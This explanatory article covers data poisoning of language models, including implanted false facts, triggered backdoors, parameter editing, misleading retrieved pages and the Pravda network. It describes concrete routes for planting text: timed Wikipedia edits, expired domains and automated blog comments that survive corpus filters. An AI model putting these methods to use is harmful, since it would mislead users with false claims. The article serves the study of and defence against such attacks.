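# Implanting false facts in language models by poisoning their training data, and why security definitions call it a trivial win

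## How models learn facts from text and how security games work

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their factual knowledge from the text they train on. Anyone who controls part of that text can therefore teach a model something false. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in which an attacker changes the training text so that the model learns that elephants can fly, then asks it whether elephants can fly. They call this a trivial win and do not count it as a break under their formal definition of security for AI systems.

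An attacker who plants a false sentence in the huge body of text used to train a language model can cause the model to repeat it to users. Security definitions don't count this as a breach, even when the falsehood is obvious. Understanding how the attack works and why it isn't counted takes some knowledge of how language models train and how cryptographers use games to define security.

### Learning by predicting the next word

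A language model is a program that reads text and gives every possible next word a probability. (Strictly, it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Given "The capital of France is", a well-trained model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over other words, such as "a" or "home". To write an answer, the system picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

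Training sets the probabilities a model gives to each possible next word. The developer starts with a model whose parameters, its internal numbers, are random, and runs it over a corpus, the body of text chosen for training. At each position, the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually comes next. If that word is "Paris" and the model gave it a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.99 it is 0.01. The program then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next batch of text. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood, because it looks for the parameters that would make the corpus most probable.

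This calculation does not check any statement against the world, as Aboulalaâ (2026) stresses in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. Suppose four passages in a corpus begin with "Elephants can". One continues with "swim", which is true, and three, all planted, continue with "fly". A model that gave "swim" a probability of 0.9 and "fly" 0.1 would favour the true statement, but its average loss on the four passages would be 1.75. A model that matched the corpus, giving "swim" 0.25 and "fly" 0.75, would have a loss of 0.56, the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes the model towards "fly". In Aboulalaâ's account, a high probability indicates agreement with the corpus, which may or may not agree with reality.

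Real models do more than count continuations, because they have to handle text that was not in their training data. A model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, and passages with similar continuations end up with similar lists. What the model learns from one wording therefore carries over to others. This is why a model trained on encyclopedia articles can answer questions that do not appear in them, and why a model can repeat a planted claim when answering a question that was not in the planted text.

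How often a fact appears in the training text also affects how reliably a model learns it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note that large models seldom err on facts that come up often, such as Einstein's birthday. But if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, we should expect a model that has had only this kind of training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the corpus contains no errors.

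Training does filter out some errors, and the exception is instructive. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The test was how much probability a model gave the correct solution when set against every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that merely copied frequencies would score exactly 50%. Where the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59.0%, while three smaller ones showed no preference for it. Where all the wrong solutions to a type of problem followed one consistent false rule, the figure stayed between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size. (Krestnikov puts the shortfall below 50% down to the false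 solutions being slightly shorter.)

These are tiny models doing school mathematics, and one false rule of a different design did lose ground to the truth, for reasons Krestnikov could not explain. But someone who plants a claim will normally want every copy to agree, and next-word training was worst at filtering out consistent falsehoods of that kind.

### The stages of training, and who can reach the data

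Developers train a model in several stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. The stages differ in what text they use and who can alter it.

Models learn most of what they know during pretraining, the first stage of training. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence reports in *K2-Horizon* (2026) that it pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, and several smaller ones on 22 trillion. Machines wrote about 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining data. Nobody can read this much text. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that developers scrape data from so many sources that attackers have many places to target. Anyone who can publish or edit a page that a developer later collects can influence pretraining data, as can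 anyone who compiles the datasets that developers download.

Continued pretraining, which some developers call mid-training, uses the same next-word objective on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. K2-Horizon used about 1.9 trillion tokens in this phase. Other organisations use continued pretraining to add a language or a specialist field to a finished model they did not build. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026), which adapts a model to Slovene, describes this as the phase that builds the model's knowledge. Because somebody selects the text, an outsider who publishes a web page is less likely to get it into the training data. The people who select the text, and their suppliers, are best placed to plant a claim.

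Fine-tuning (in full, supervised fine-tuning) trains the model on examples of requests with good responses. It is needed because a pretrained model treats an instruction as text to continue, and may well follow a question with more questions. The Slovene team says fine-tuning lets a model express the knowledge it already has. Staff and contractors write many of the examples, and companies that adapt a model for their own use supply others. NIST points out that developers may also gather examples from large numbers of people, and an attacker could be one of them.

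Preference training comes last. In the usual version, described in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), people choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. A separate model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to produce responses that score well. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, lists upvotes on Reddit and the verdicts of other AI models as alternatives to paid raters. Anyone who can cast those votes, or influence the model that does the judging, therefore has some influence over the training. A rater who always preferred the answer in which elephants fly would push the language model toward the same false claim as the planted text, even though the rater's choices contain no new claim about elephants.

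Later training stages partly repair the errors a model learns in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues accept that models fresh from pretraining may reproduce errors in their corpus, and they cite evidence that later training reduces some of these, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Developers know about those errors and can train against them. A false claim that nobody has thought to look for is harder to fix. Villa and colleagues assume that the developer neither detects data poisoning nor fixes it in the later stages, but that assumption needs evidence.

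Data poisoning means adding or altering training text to change what the trained model does. Some poisoning works only with a trigger, a phrase or pattern in the prompt that switches on a planted behaviour. A behaviour that stays hidden until its trigger appears is called a backdoor. The false claim that elephants can fly needs no trigger, because the model repeats it in answer to an ordinary question.

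Retrieval means fetching documents when a user asks a question and placing them in the model's context, the text it works from while answering, without training on them. A false web page can mislead a model this way too, but once someone removes the page, the next answer no longer draws on it, whereas a claim learned in training stays in the parameters until further training changes them. NIST lists control over training data and control over the documents a model fetches as two distinct attacker capabilities.

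### Security as a game

Cryptographers have spent four decades working out how to define security precisely, and Villa and colleagues borrow their method. A security game is a procedure in which an adversary with stated powers tries to meet a stated winning condition. The adversary can be any program, using any strategy within those powers.

A security game can test whether a locked box hides its contents. A referee flips a fair coin, locks it in the box with the result facing up, and gives the box to an adversary. The adversary may weigh the box or shine a light on it, but may not open it. It wins if it correctly names heads or tails. Guessing without examining the box wins half the time, so the adversary's advantage is defined as its probability of winning minus 0.5. An adversary that wins 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.10, which means the box leaks some information about the coin.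 The box is secure in this game if no adversary can achieve an advantage noticeably above zero.

The result of a security game depends on what the adversary is allowed to do. If it is allowed to open the box, it wins every time, even against the best box on the market. Its advantage is then 0.50 against every box, so the number no longer shows how good a box is. Designers of encryption games face the same problem, so they forbid the adversary to ask for the decryption of the message it is trying to crack.

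The baseline varies with the game. For an AI system that sometimes errs when nobody is attacking it, Villa and colleagues use the rate of those errors as the baseline. The formula for the score also varies. In *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, Rogaway (2004) has the adversary say which of two situations it is in. Its score is how often it says "the first" when that is right minus how often it says so when that is wrong. An adversary that is right 60% of the time in either situation scores 0.20 by this formula, instead of the 0.10 found by subtracting a 50% baseline for guessing, but both scores give the same information.

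Rogaway's example concerns pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random string into a longer one that should look random. Suppose a generator turns any 100 random bits into 200 zeros. The adversary receives a string from either the generator or true coin flips, and must tell which. It answers "generator" if the string is all zeros. True coin flips produce 200 zeros with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰, so the adversary's advantage is almost exactly 1, and the generator is worthless. Rogaway calls an advantage of 0.9 large and one of 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, small.

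An adversary that tries every possible starting string can break even a good generator, but trying every 100-bit string would take 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. Cryptographers therefore require only that no adversary with a reasonable amount of computing time gains a significant advantage. Some let the user of the system decide what "reasonable" and "significant" mean, and others define both words mathematically.

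Rogaway recalls that before 1982, cryptography consisted of schemes and attacks, and the only reason to trust a scheme was that clever people had failed to break it. In 1982, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined what it means for encryption to keep a message private, and proved that a particular scheme met the definition provided that a certain mathematical problem is hard. Such a proof covers attacks that nobody has yet invented, but it requires someone to first write down what the adversary may do and what counts as success.

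Rogaway insists, however, that definitions are useful for more than proofs. A definition makes a loosely held idea precise, so people can argue about the same thing and know where to look for trouble. When the US National Security Agency released a scheme for encrypting and authenticating messages together, Rogaway broke it in less than a day, and three other researchers broke it independently. Rogaway says the flaw was fairly obvious to anyone who understood the definition of that goal, which had appeared only shortly before.

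Such definitions often give the adversary more power than any real attacker has. The standard game for block ciphers, which protect cash machines and web browsers, lets the adversary obtain the encryption of any text it likes. Rogaway defends this because existing ciphers withstand such an adversary and designers can build on the guarantee. Assuming an adversary that may rewrite the training text at every stage, as in the elephant example, is similarly pessimistic. That adversary is also much like the one that may open the box.

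People still have to decide the rules, and cryptographers have got them wrong. In 1995 Mihir Bellare and Rogaway published a definition for protocols that give two parties a shared secret key. Charles Rackoff soon showed that a protocol could satisfy the definition and still be unsafe in some applications, because the rules wrongly required the adversary's attempt on the key to be its last move. Bellare and Rogaway removed the restriction. Rogaway advises expecting such mistakes in any first definition of a complicated goal, which would include security for AI systems.

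## What counts as an implanted false fact

People cannot settle whether a planted answer is a security failure until they agree on what a planted answer is. A claim is an implanted false fact in a particular model when it meets four conditions:

1. The claim is false.
2. The model learned it from text in its training corpus.
3. An adversary put that text there so that the model would give the claim.
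4. The model gives the claim in answer to ordinary questions, with no trigger in the prompt.

The flying-elephant example from Villa and colleagues meets all four conditions. Meeting them does not show whether the model in any sense believes the claim, which requires other experiments.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, produced implanted false facts in real models. They pretrained models from scratch on text that included invented chats, in which an assistant always gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison, and then put the models through fine-tuning and preference training. When they asked a model with 7 billion parameters whether Texas is larger than California, it replied that Texas is slightly smaller and gave an area for each state, both wrong. (Texas is about 60% larger.)

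For each comparison, Zhang and colleagues wrote 50 questions, used 40 in the planted chats and kept ten for testing. A model that repeats a claim only in reply to the exact wording it trained on has memorised a string, so "ordinary questions" must include questions that were not in the planted text. They counted a success whenever the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. This is a slightly weaker test than checking whether the model states the claim, since a model could favour the false answer in this way and still reply that it doesn't know.

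A false claim counts as implanted only if the model learned it from planted text. The cleanest way to check this is to train two models, one with the planted text and one without. If the first gives the claim in answer to 70 out of 100 questions and the second to 2, the planted text accounts for 68 of the 70 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison with unpoisoned models of the same sizes. Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial chatbot can do the same for that chatbot, because it requires training the model twice.

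The claim must be false, because otherwise the definition would cover a museum that corrects its Wikipedia entry so that chatbots will give the right opening hours. Someone must also be able to establish that it is false. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) did not count a claim as false just because a web search found no support for it. They required either authoritative evidence that contradicted the claim or, if the claim asserted that something existed, its absence from a complete official record that would have listed it.

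### Errors nobody planted

A lot of the false text in a corpus got there by accident. The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has appeared in scientific papers and in the output of language models. Gizmodo traces it to scans of two 1950s papers from the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. According to one investigator, software may have read across two columns of a 1959 paper and joined unrelated lines into one sentence.

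Training treats an accident like this the same way as a planted claim, because the loss depends only on the words. The accident is also no easier to remove. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, points out that a filter for the phrase would also remove articles explaining that it is a mistake. The publisher Elsevier tried to justify the term before issuing a correction.

The definition still needs an adversary, because an adversary adapts to defenses. A scanning error does not change when a developer installs a filter, but a person who wants the model to say something false can reword the text to get past the filter, or choose a claim the developer is unlikely to check. Villa and colleagues make the same distinction by counting honest errors in the baseline of their game.

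An adversary in this sense need not intend harm. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes a research team that published information about a disease it had made up, which chatbots then described as real. The researchers were adversaries in this sense, and so is an activist who publishes false pages to protest AI companies. The disease counts as an implanted false fact only if the chatbots learned it in training, but they may have looked it up instead.

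### Answers that need a trigger

A false answer that appears only with a trigger is a backdoor. Three of the four attacks Zhang and colleagues tested were backdoors. In one, the trigger made models answer up to 100% of prompts with gibberish, but their output without it was indistinguishable from that of unpoisoned models.

A backdoor can pass any test whose author doesn't know the trigger. An implanted false fact is easier to detect, because anyone who asks the relevant question sees the false answer. It also reaches far more people, because users will ask that question without having heard of the attack.

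Not all researchers draw this line the same way. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) treat a trigger as a standard part of poisoning, and describe an attack without one as using an "identity trigger", an operation that leaves the prompt unchanged. In the NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) use the term "targeted poisoning" for attacks that alter a model's behaviour on particular queries, and their example is queries containing a trigger word. By that description, "elephants" might count as a trigger, since almost any question about whether elephants can fly contains the word.

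To tell a trigger from a topic, one can change the suspect part of the prompt and check whether the correct answer changes too. Replacing "elephants" with "sparrows" changes the correct answer, so "elephants" is the topic. Adding a meaningless code word to the end doesn't change the correct answer, so if the model's answer flips, the code word is a trigger. The same applies to subtler patterns, such as the sentence structures used in some of the attacks that Fendley and colleagues review.

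The test gives an awkward result for a model that says elephants can fly, but only when asked in French. The test counts French as a trigger because the correct answer is the same in every language. Yet millions of people would set off that trigger without trying, and for them the claim works just like an implanted false fact.

### Facts written directly into the parameters

Someone who has a copy of a model can change what it says without touching any training text. *PoisonGPT* (Huynh and Hardouin, 2023) edited GPT-J-6B, a free model from the research group EleutherAI, to answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man to land on the moon. It used Rank-One Model Editing, a published technique that finds where a model stores an association between a subject and a fact and changes the numbers there. The edited model still answered another question correctly.

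They then uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, under EleutherAI's name with one letter missing. Its accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points. Huynh and Hardouin take this as evidence that standard tests can hardly detect such an edit. The evidence is weak because ToxiGen is about toxic language, and a change in a model's knowledge of the moon landings would be unlikely to affect its score. A benchmark of historical questions might have caught the edit, but only if it included a question the edit affected.

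A student who asks this model about the moon gets the same kind of answer as from a model with an implanted false fact, but the attacker needs different access and the developer needs a different defence. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack on the parameters model poisoning, to distinguish it from data poisoning. Inspecting the corpus can reveal planted text, but GPT-J's corpus contained none. A suspicious user also cannot easily check a model by repeating its training. Huynh and Hardouin note that this often costs too much, and that randomness in the hardware makes it practically impossible to reproduce the parameters exactly.

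### False pages read at answer time

A false web page can also mislead a chatbot that has never trained on it. In 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. He ranked himself first in a made-up South Dakota contest, above real reporters who had agreed to appear and others he had invented. Germain told Scientific American that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the results as fact within 24 hours (*The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*).

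The models had not learned anything. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* explains that chatbots sometimes search the live web and build an answer from what they find. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that hardly anybody had searched for the subject, so one page could easily dominate. Germain did the same with an article about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. When the *Scientific American* interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's AI summary described two of the invented officers.

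Germain's test was a stunt, with no control group. Zhu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on research agents, programs that take a question, carry out many searches and write a report. They took 100 research tasks and had a language model invent a false conclusion for each. For a question about simulating catalysts, for instance, the false conclusion was that a chemistry program had a new command that solved the problem and that 92% of research groups in the field had adopted it. The same model then wrote documents supporting each conclusion, in the style of papers, news articles, blogs and social media posts, and attributed them to institutions of high, medium or low standing. The researchers kept 5,933 documents, all of which five AI models with web access had classed as misleading. (One of the five was the model that wrote them.)

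The researchers tested two open-source agent programs, each running on three different language models. They placed the false documents among the agents' ordinary search results and left the models' parameters, instructions and tools unchanged. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it merely quoted or rejected it. The failure rate was 0% in all six set-ups when there were no false documents, and averaged 54.7% when there was one. Adding more raised the average only slightly, to a peak of 61.0% with three.

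The zero does not mean that the agents made no mistakes. The invented conclusions were so specific, down to made-up percentages, that no agent would have arrived at them by chance. That makes it easy to trace the failures to the documents. Zhu and colleagues went further and split each failure rate into two parts:

failure rate = share of tasks in which the agent found a false document × share of those in which it accepted the conclusion

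In one set-up, the agent found a false document in 72% of tasks and accepted the false conclusion in 76.4% of those, or 55.0% of all tasks. No agent accepted a false conclusion in a task where it had not found a false document.

Real attackers may do better or worse than 54.7%. The researchers put the documents into the pool of search results themselves, whereas an attacker has to get a page to rank. A commercial system, Gemini Deep Research, failed in 27% of tasks with one document and 54% with three, but the researchers had to give it the documents as local files. They also describe their subject as unreliable material already on the web, not a deliberate attack. The agents got the false conclusions from documents they read during the tasks, so these were not implanted false facts.

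### Why deleting the page cures only one of them

A model's answer comes from the probabilities p(answer | q, d, θ), where q is the user's question, d is the documents the system has fetched and θ is the model's parameters. Germain's article changed only d, so deleting it changes the next answer. Training on a poisoned corpus changes θ, and deleting the planted page afterward doesn't undo that change.

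Google's remedy acts on d. Its spam policies forbid attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search engine, and a page that breaks them can lose its place in the results. PPC Land, a marketing news site, dates that wording to May 15, 2026, and says it only applies existing rules. A policy like this can keep Germain's page away from the model, but it cannot remove a claim from the model's parameters.

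Even for retrieval, deleting one page may not be enough, because other pages may have repeated its claim. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published a rival article claiming the hot-dog title, but the chatbot still named Germain as champion. Germain guesses that other pages had by then repeated his original claim, including the BBC's own report, which said the claim was untrue. A developer might also collect the original page for a future training corpus while it is still online, and the retrieval error could then become an implanted false fact in the next model.

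Timing is sometimes enough to tell a retrieval error from a learned one. Developers do not train and release a new model overnight, so a claim that chatbots repeat within a day of its first publication almost certainly came from a search. When a false page has been online for years, an observer has to experiment, and the most useful test is to turn web search off and ask again. The observer can run a downloadable model on a computer with no internet connection, but has to trust that a commercial chatbot's search setting works.

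Links under an answer are weaker evidence. Germain says that some answers have no links and that others link to pages that don't contain the information. Leaving search on can also hide an implanted false fact, because the model may find a correct page and answer from that instead. The table shows what an observer should expect from each kind of error, assuming no other pages repeat the claim.

| Kind of error | Ordinary question, search off | After deleting the false page | After retraining on a clean corpus |
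|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted false fact | False answer | No change | Correct answer |
| Honest error in the corpus | False answer | No change | Correct answer |
| Backdoor | Correct answer, unless the trigger is present | No change | Correct answer, even with the trigger |
| Edited parameters | False answer | No false page to delete | Correct answer |
| Page read at answer time | No false answer | False answer stops | No change while the page is online |

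An implanted false fact and an honest error give identical results in every column. An investigator has to find the text in the corpus and work out who put it there and why to tell them apart.

### Borderline cases

A claim that was true when it was written should still count as an implanted false fact if someone republishes it after it has become false so that models will repeat it. Suppose an airline loses its safety certificate and republishes hundreds of old articles reporting that it has one, so that chatbots will keep saying so. Each article was accurate on its original date, but the chatbots' claim is now false, as the airline intended. By contrast, a model that learned from old news stories may name a prime minister who has since left office. That is an ordinary error, because nobody put the stories there to mislead.

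A false claim can also become true later, so a claim needs a date before anyone can judge whether it is false. The *Scientific American* interviewer suggested that Germain make the lie true by holding a hot-dog contest in South Dakota. Winning it would make Germain a champion, but the contest in the original article would still never have happened.

A claim about which product is better usually fails the falsehood condition, because no authoritative evidence settles it. Zhang and colleagues planted 50 such preferences, for example that HP makes more reliable printers than Epson, alongside 50 factual comparisons, such as one between Texas and California. They chose the favoured product at random, but for the factual comparisons they always chose the wrong answer. The method was the same for both, and a company might well pay more to plant a product preference. However, changing a model's answer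 about products is better described as implanting a preference, and an average over all 100 pairs would not measure how well the method implants false facts. A specific claim within a dispute can still qualify. For example, the claim that every independent test found HP more reliable can be checked.

A one-sided selection of true statements is the most difficult case. Suppose three of a drug's ten trials found that it worked and the other seven found that it did not. The manufacturer publishes thousands of accurate pages about the three. If the model then tells a user that trials have consistently found the drug effective, its claim is false, and it learned the claim from text that the manufacturer planted for that purpose. The claim meets all four conditions even though every planted sentence is true. If the model only describes the three trials and leaves out the rest, it misleads the user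 without stating anything false, and the definition does not cover this.

Checking planted pages for errors would not stop the manufacturer. A similar attack on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, is called clean-label poisoning because every example the attacker alters still has the correct label. Fendley and colleagues describe it as generally subtler and harder to detect than poisoning with wrong labels.

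The manufacturer could get the same false answer from the model by having the seven unfavourable trials removed from a dataset before training. That answer would fall outside the definition because the manufacturer would have planted no text. Fendley and colleagues found that almost all research on poisoning concerns inserting or substituting text, and they call deletion understudied.

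## How false text reaches a training corpus

A planted sentence has to get through several steps before a model trains on it. Someone publishes it on a web page, which a crawler, a program that goes from page to page making copies, then has to visit. Extraction software keeps the readable text and discards menus and code. Filters then drop pages that look like spam or are in the wrong language, and deduplication removes copies of pages the corpus already holds. Some developers also have a language model rewrite what remains in cleaner prose.

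Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free public archive, instead of crawling the web themselves. It releases a new crawl of roughly 2 billion pages every month, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by DFRLab, the digital forensics lab of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. An outsider cannot know which pages a developer will keep. Most early research on poisoning ignored this problem by assuming that the attacker could already change the corpus. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues asked whether an outsider could get anything into it in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023).

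### Expired addresses and Wikipedia snapshots

Large image datasets at the time were mostly lists of web addresses with captions, and users had to download the pictures from the original sites. If a site's owner let the domain expire, someone else could buy it and serve different pictures to anyone who downloaded the dataset later. Carlini and colleagues priced the expired domains in ten datasets. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million images each. COYO-700M was already vulnerable when it was released, because compiling it had taken nearly a year and some of the domains had expired by then.

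The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset to find out whether anyone still downloaded it. They served no pictures and logged the requests, and over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs of earlier poisoning and found none. The one suspicious domain, in an older dataset, belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

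Someone who buys an address controls the picture but not the caption, so this attack would not teach a language model a false sentence. An attacker can plant text through Wikipedia, which forbids crawling of its live site and instead publishes complete copies. It made those of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a false edit that is copied before they undo it stays in that copy permanently. Articles were copied in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when a given one would be copied.

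Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of editing records, without making any edits themselves, that well-timed false edits could have got into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers concede that nobody would achieve this in practice, because Wikipedia blocks accounts that make bad edits on such a scale. Blocking would do less to stop someone who wanted to change a single article.

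Image datasets can guard against altered files by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone changes the file. Six of the datasets now do this, and the most popular download tool can check the hashes. However, of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, including any that a site had only resized. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes at all.

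For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed holding each copy back for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. They estimated that a one-day wait would catch 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

Neither remedy works for ordinary web pages, which have no trusted original to compare them with and no community of editors watching them. Such pages make up most of a pretraining corpus.

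### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open corpus. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to insert text into the rest and chose public discussion interfaces, such as blog comment sections. These let strangers add text to pages they do not own, including respectable pages that crawlers already visit. Propagandists have long used automated accounts to post in bulk on social media, and the same tools work on comment sections. An attacker who spreads enough comments across enough pages will reach some that a developer collects, without needing to know which ones in advance.

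The researchers call their method for estimating how many would get through HALFLIFE. It multiplies three probabilities, each measured among the pages that passed the step before:

P(planted text enters the corpus) = P(page takes comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and found comment systems on 3.4%. They then tested planted text on saved copies of pages with comments, posting nothing on real websites. They replaced the comments with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words and ran the pages through the extraction program used for Dolma 3. The planted text survived extraction 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed Dolma 3's filters. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimate that planted comments could reach the corpus through 0.13% of crawled pages.

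The table follows a million crawled pages through these steps, on the assumption that an attacker tries to comment on every one.

| Step | Share that gets through | Pages left | Who could stop planted text here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment system | 3.4% | 34,000 | Site owners, by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people post, or moderating |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 24,400 | Corpus builders, by stripping out comments |
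| Rule-based filters (length, repetition, blocked addresses) | 28.8% | 7,000 | Corpus builders, by blocking sites known to carry planted text |
| English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 | Nobody, if the planted text is in good English |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 | Corpus builders, by scoring comments separately from the page |
| Deduplication | No measurable loss | 1,300 | Corpus builders, by comparing passages as well as whole pages |

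The quality filter rates how well a page is written and does not check its facts. In one simulation, a page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored nearly 300 times the pass mark for its topic. Pages with planted comments survived filtering about as often as pages with their original ones (5.5% against 7.2%, a difference the researchers do not consider significant). Having a language model reword planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from earlier failures, did not significantly improve survival. Whether a comment survives therefore seems to depend mostly on the page around it, which the attacker does not control.

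Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% exceeds Wikipedia's 0.067%, but the comparison is loose because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of a finished corpus. The researchers use a figure of 250 poisoned documents, taken from experiments with backdoors. At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get that many into the corpus. Nearly all of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would have to post about 6,500 comments, which a person could do with automated tools.

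The true rate may be lower than 0.13%. In a larger count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 84,429, or 23%, let visitors post without an account. If an attacker could use only those, the rate would fall to about 0.03%. Some sites also have defenses against automated posting that a saved page does not show. The estimate starts from pages that a crawler has already collected, so it leaves out the chance that the next crawl skips them. It also depends on one set of filters, and the large AI companies do not publish theirs. But Graf and colleagues warn that attackers could more easily saturate the web in a language with little online text, and that developers who publish their filters let attackers test against them.

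Rewriting a training corpus with a language model protects better against backdoors than against implanted false facts. When GPT-4o-mini paraphrased poisoned pages paragraph by paragraph, random gibberish survived in 1.2% of them and a trigger phrase in 6.7%, but planted claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%. A paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning of a passage, including any false claims, while a meaningless code word is likely to be removed as a mistake.

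Anyone can buy online advertisements to put text on other people's pages, but the researchers found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. A browser fetches advertisements only after the page loads, and Common Crawl's crawler does not wait for them. A crawler that loads pages fully does little better, because most advertisements are in isolated frames whose contents are not added to the page's text. DFRLab found the same loading problem in most of Glassbridge, a network of sites that distributes Chinese state media. Its pages need a browser to load the articles, so Common Crawl had archived the pages without them.

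False text that reaches the corpus may have little effect after later training. Graf and colleagues pretrained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing planted comparisons, such as "Boeing is better than Airbus", and measured how often each model preferred the planted answer. With 0.001% of the training tokens poisoned, the rate for the largest model rose from 52.5% to 63.7%. After fine-tuning on clean examples, it was 53.6%, compared with 51.3% for an unpoisoned model.

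Those comments were formatted as chats between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. Comments in plain prose would look most natural on a real page, but even when they made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the largest model was no more inclined to give the planted answer after fine-tuning than a clean model was. The models were small, and the claims were preferences of the kind that do not count as false facts. Still, the study gives much better evidence that comments can enter a corpus than that they would change a finished chatbot.

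### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected real-world attempt to plant false text in training data is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites unconnected to the newspaper of that name. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the training of a multilingual model, reports that the network had more than 190 sites and published 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

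The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, found the sites so awkward to use that it doubted they were meant for people. It proposed that the network was flooding the web so that chatbots would repeat its claims, and named the tactic "LLM grooming". The group inferred this from the design of the sites, and its researchers wrote only of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

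The evidence of intent is firmer for another Russian operation. Главком's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg investigation, describes 73 leaked documents about projects of the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under US, British and EU sanctions. One plan for Germany called for about 200,000 web pages and monthly edits, partly to "train" six AI platforms. The documents record what the agency hoped to do, and an expert quoted in the article thinks its method was to fill search results.

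In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported apparent proof that grooming worked. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, tested ten leading chatbots on false stories the network had spread. According to infoDOCKET (2025), the chatbots repeated the 15 stories in 33.55% of responses, refuted them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%.

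Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute both the figure and the explanation. They object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions, used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. In their own test, they asked four chatbots 13 questions from locations in Britain and Switzerland, repeating each question several times, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim. Links to a Pravda site appeared in 8% (34 answers), and only four of those used the link to support the falsehood.

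All 34 links appeared in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, such as ones about biological laboratories in Armenia. None appeared when the researchers asked about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had encountered data voids, subjects on which a search finds little reliable coverage, as with Germain's hot-dog contest.

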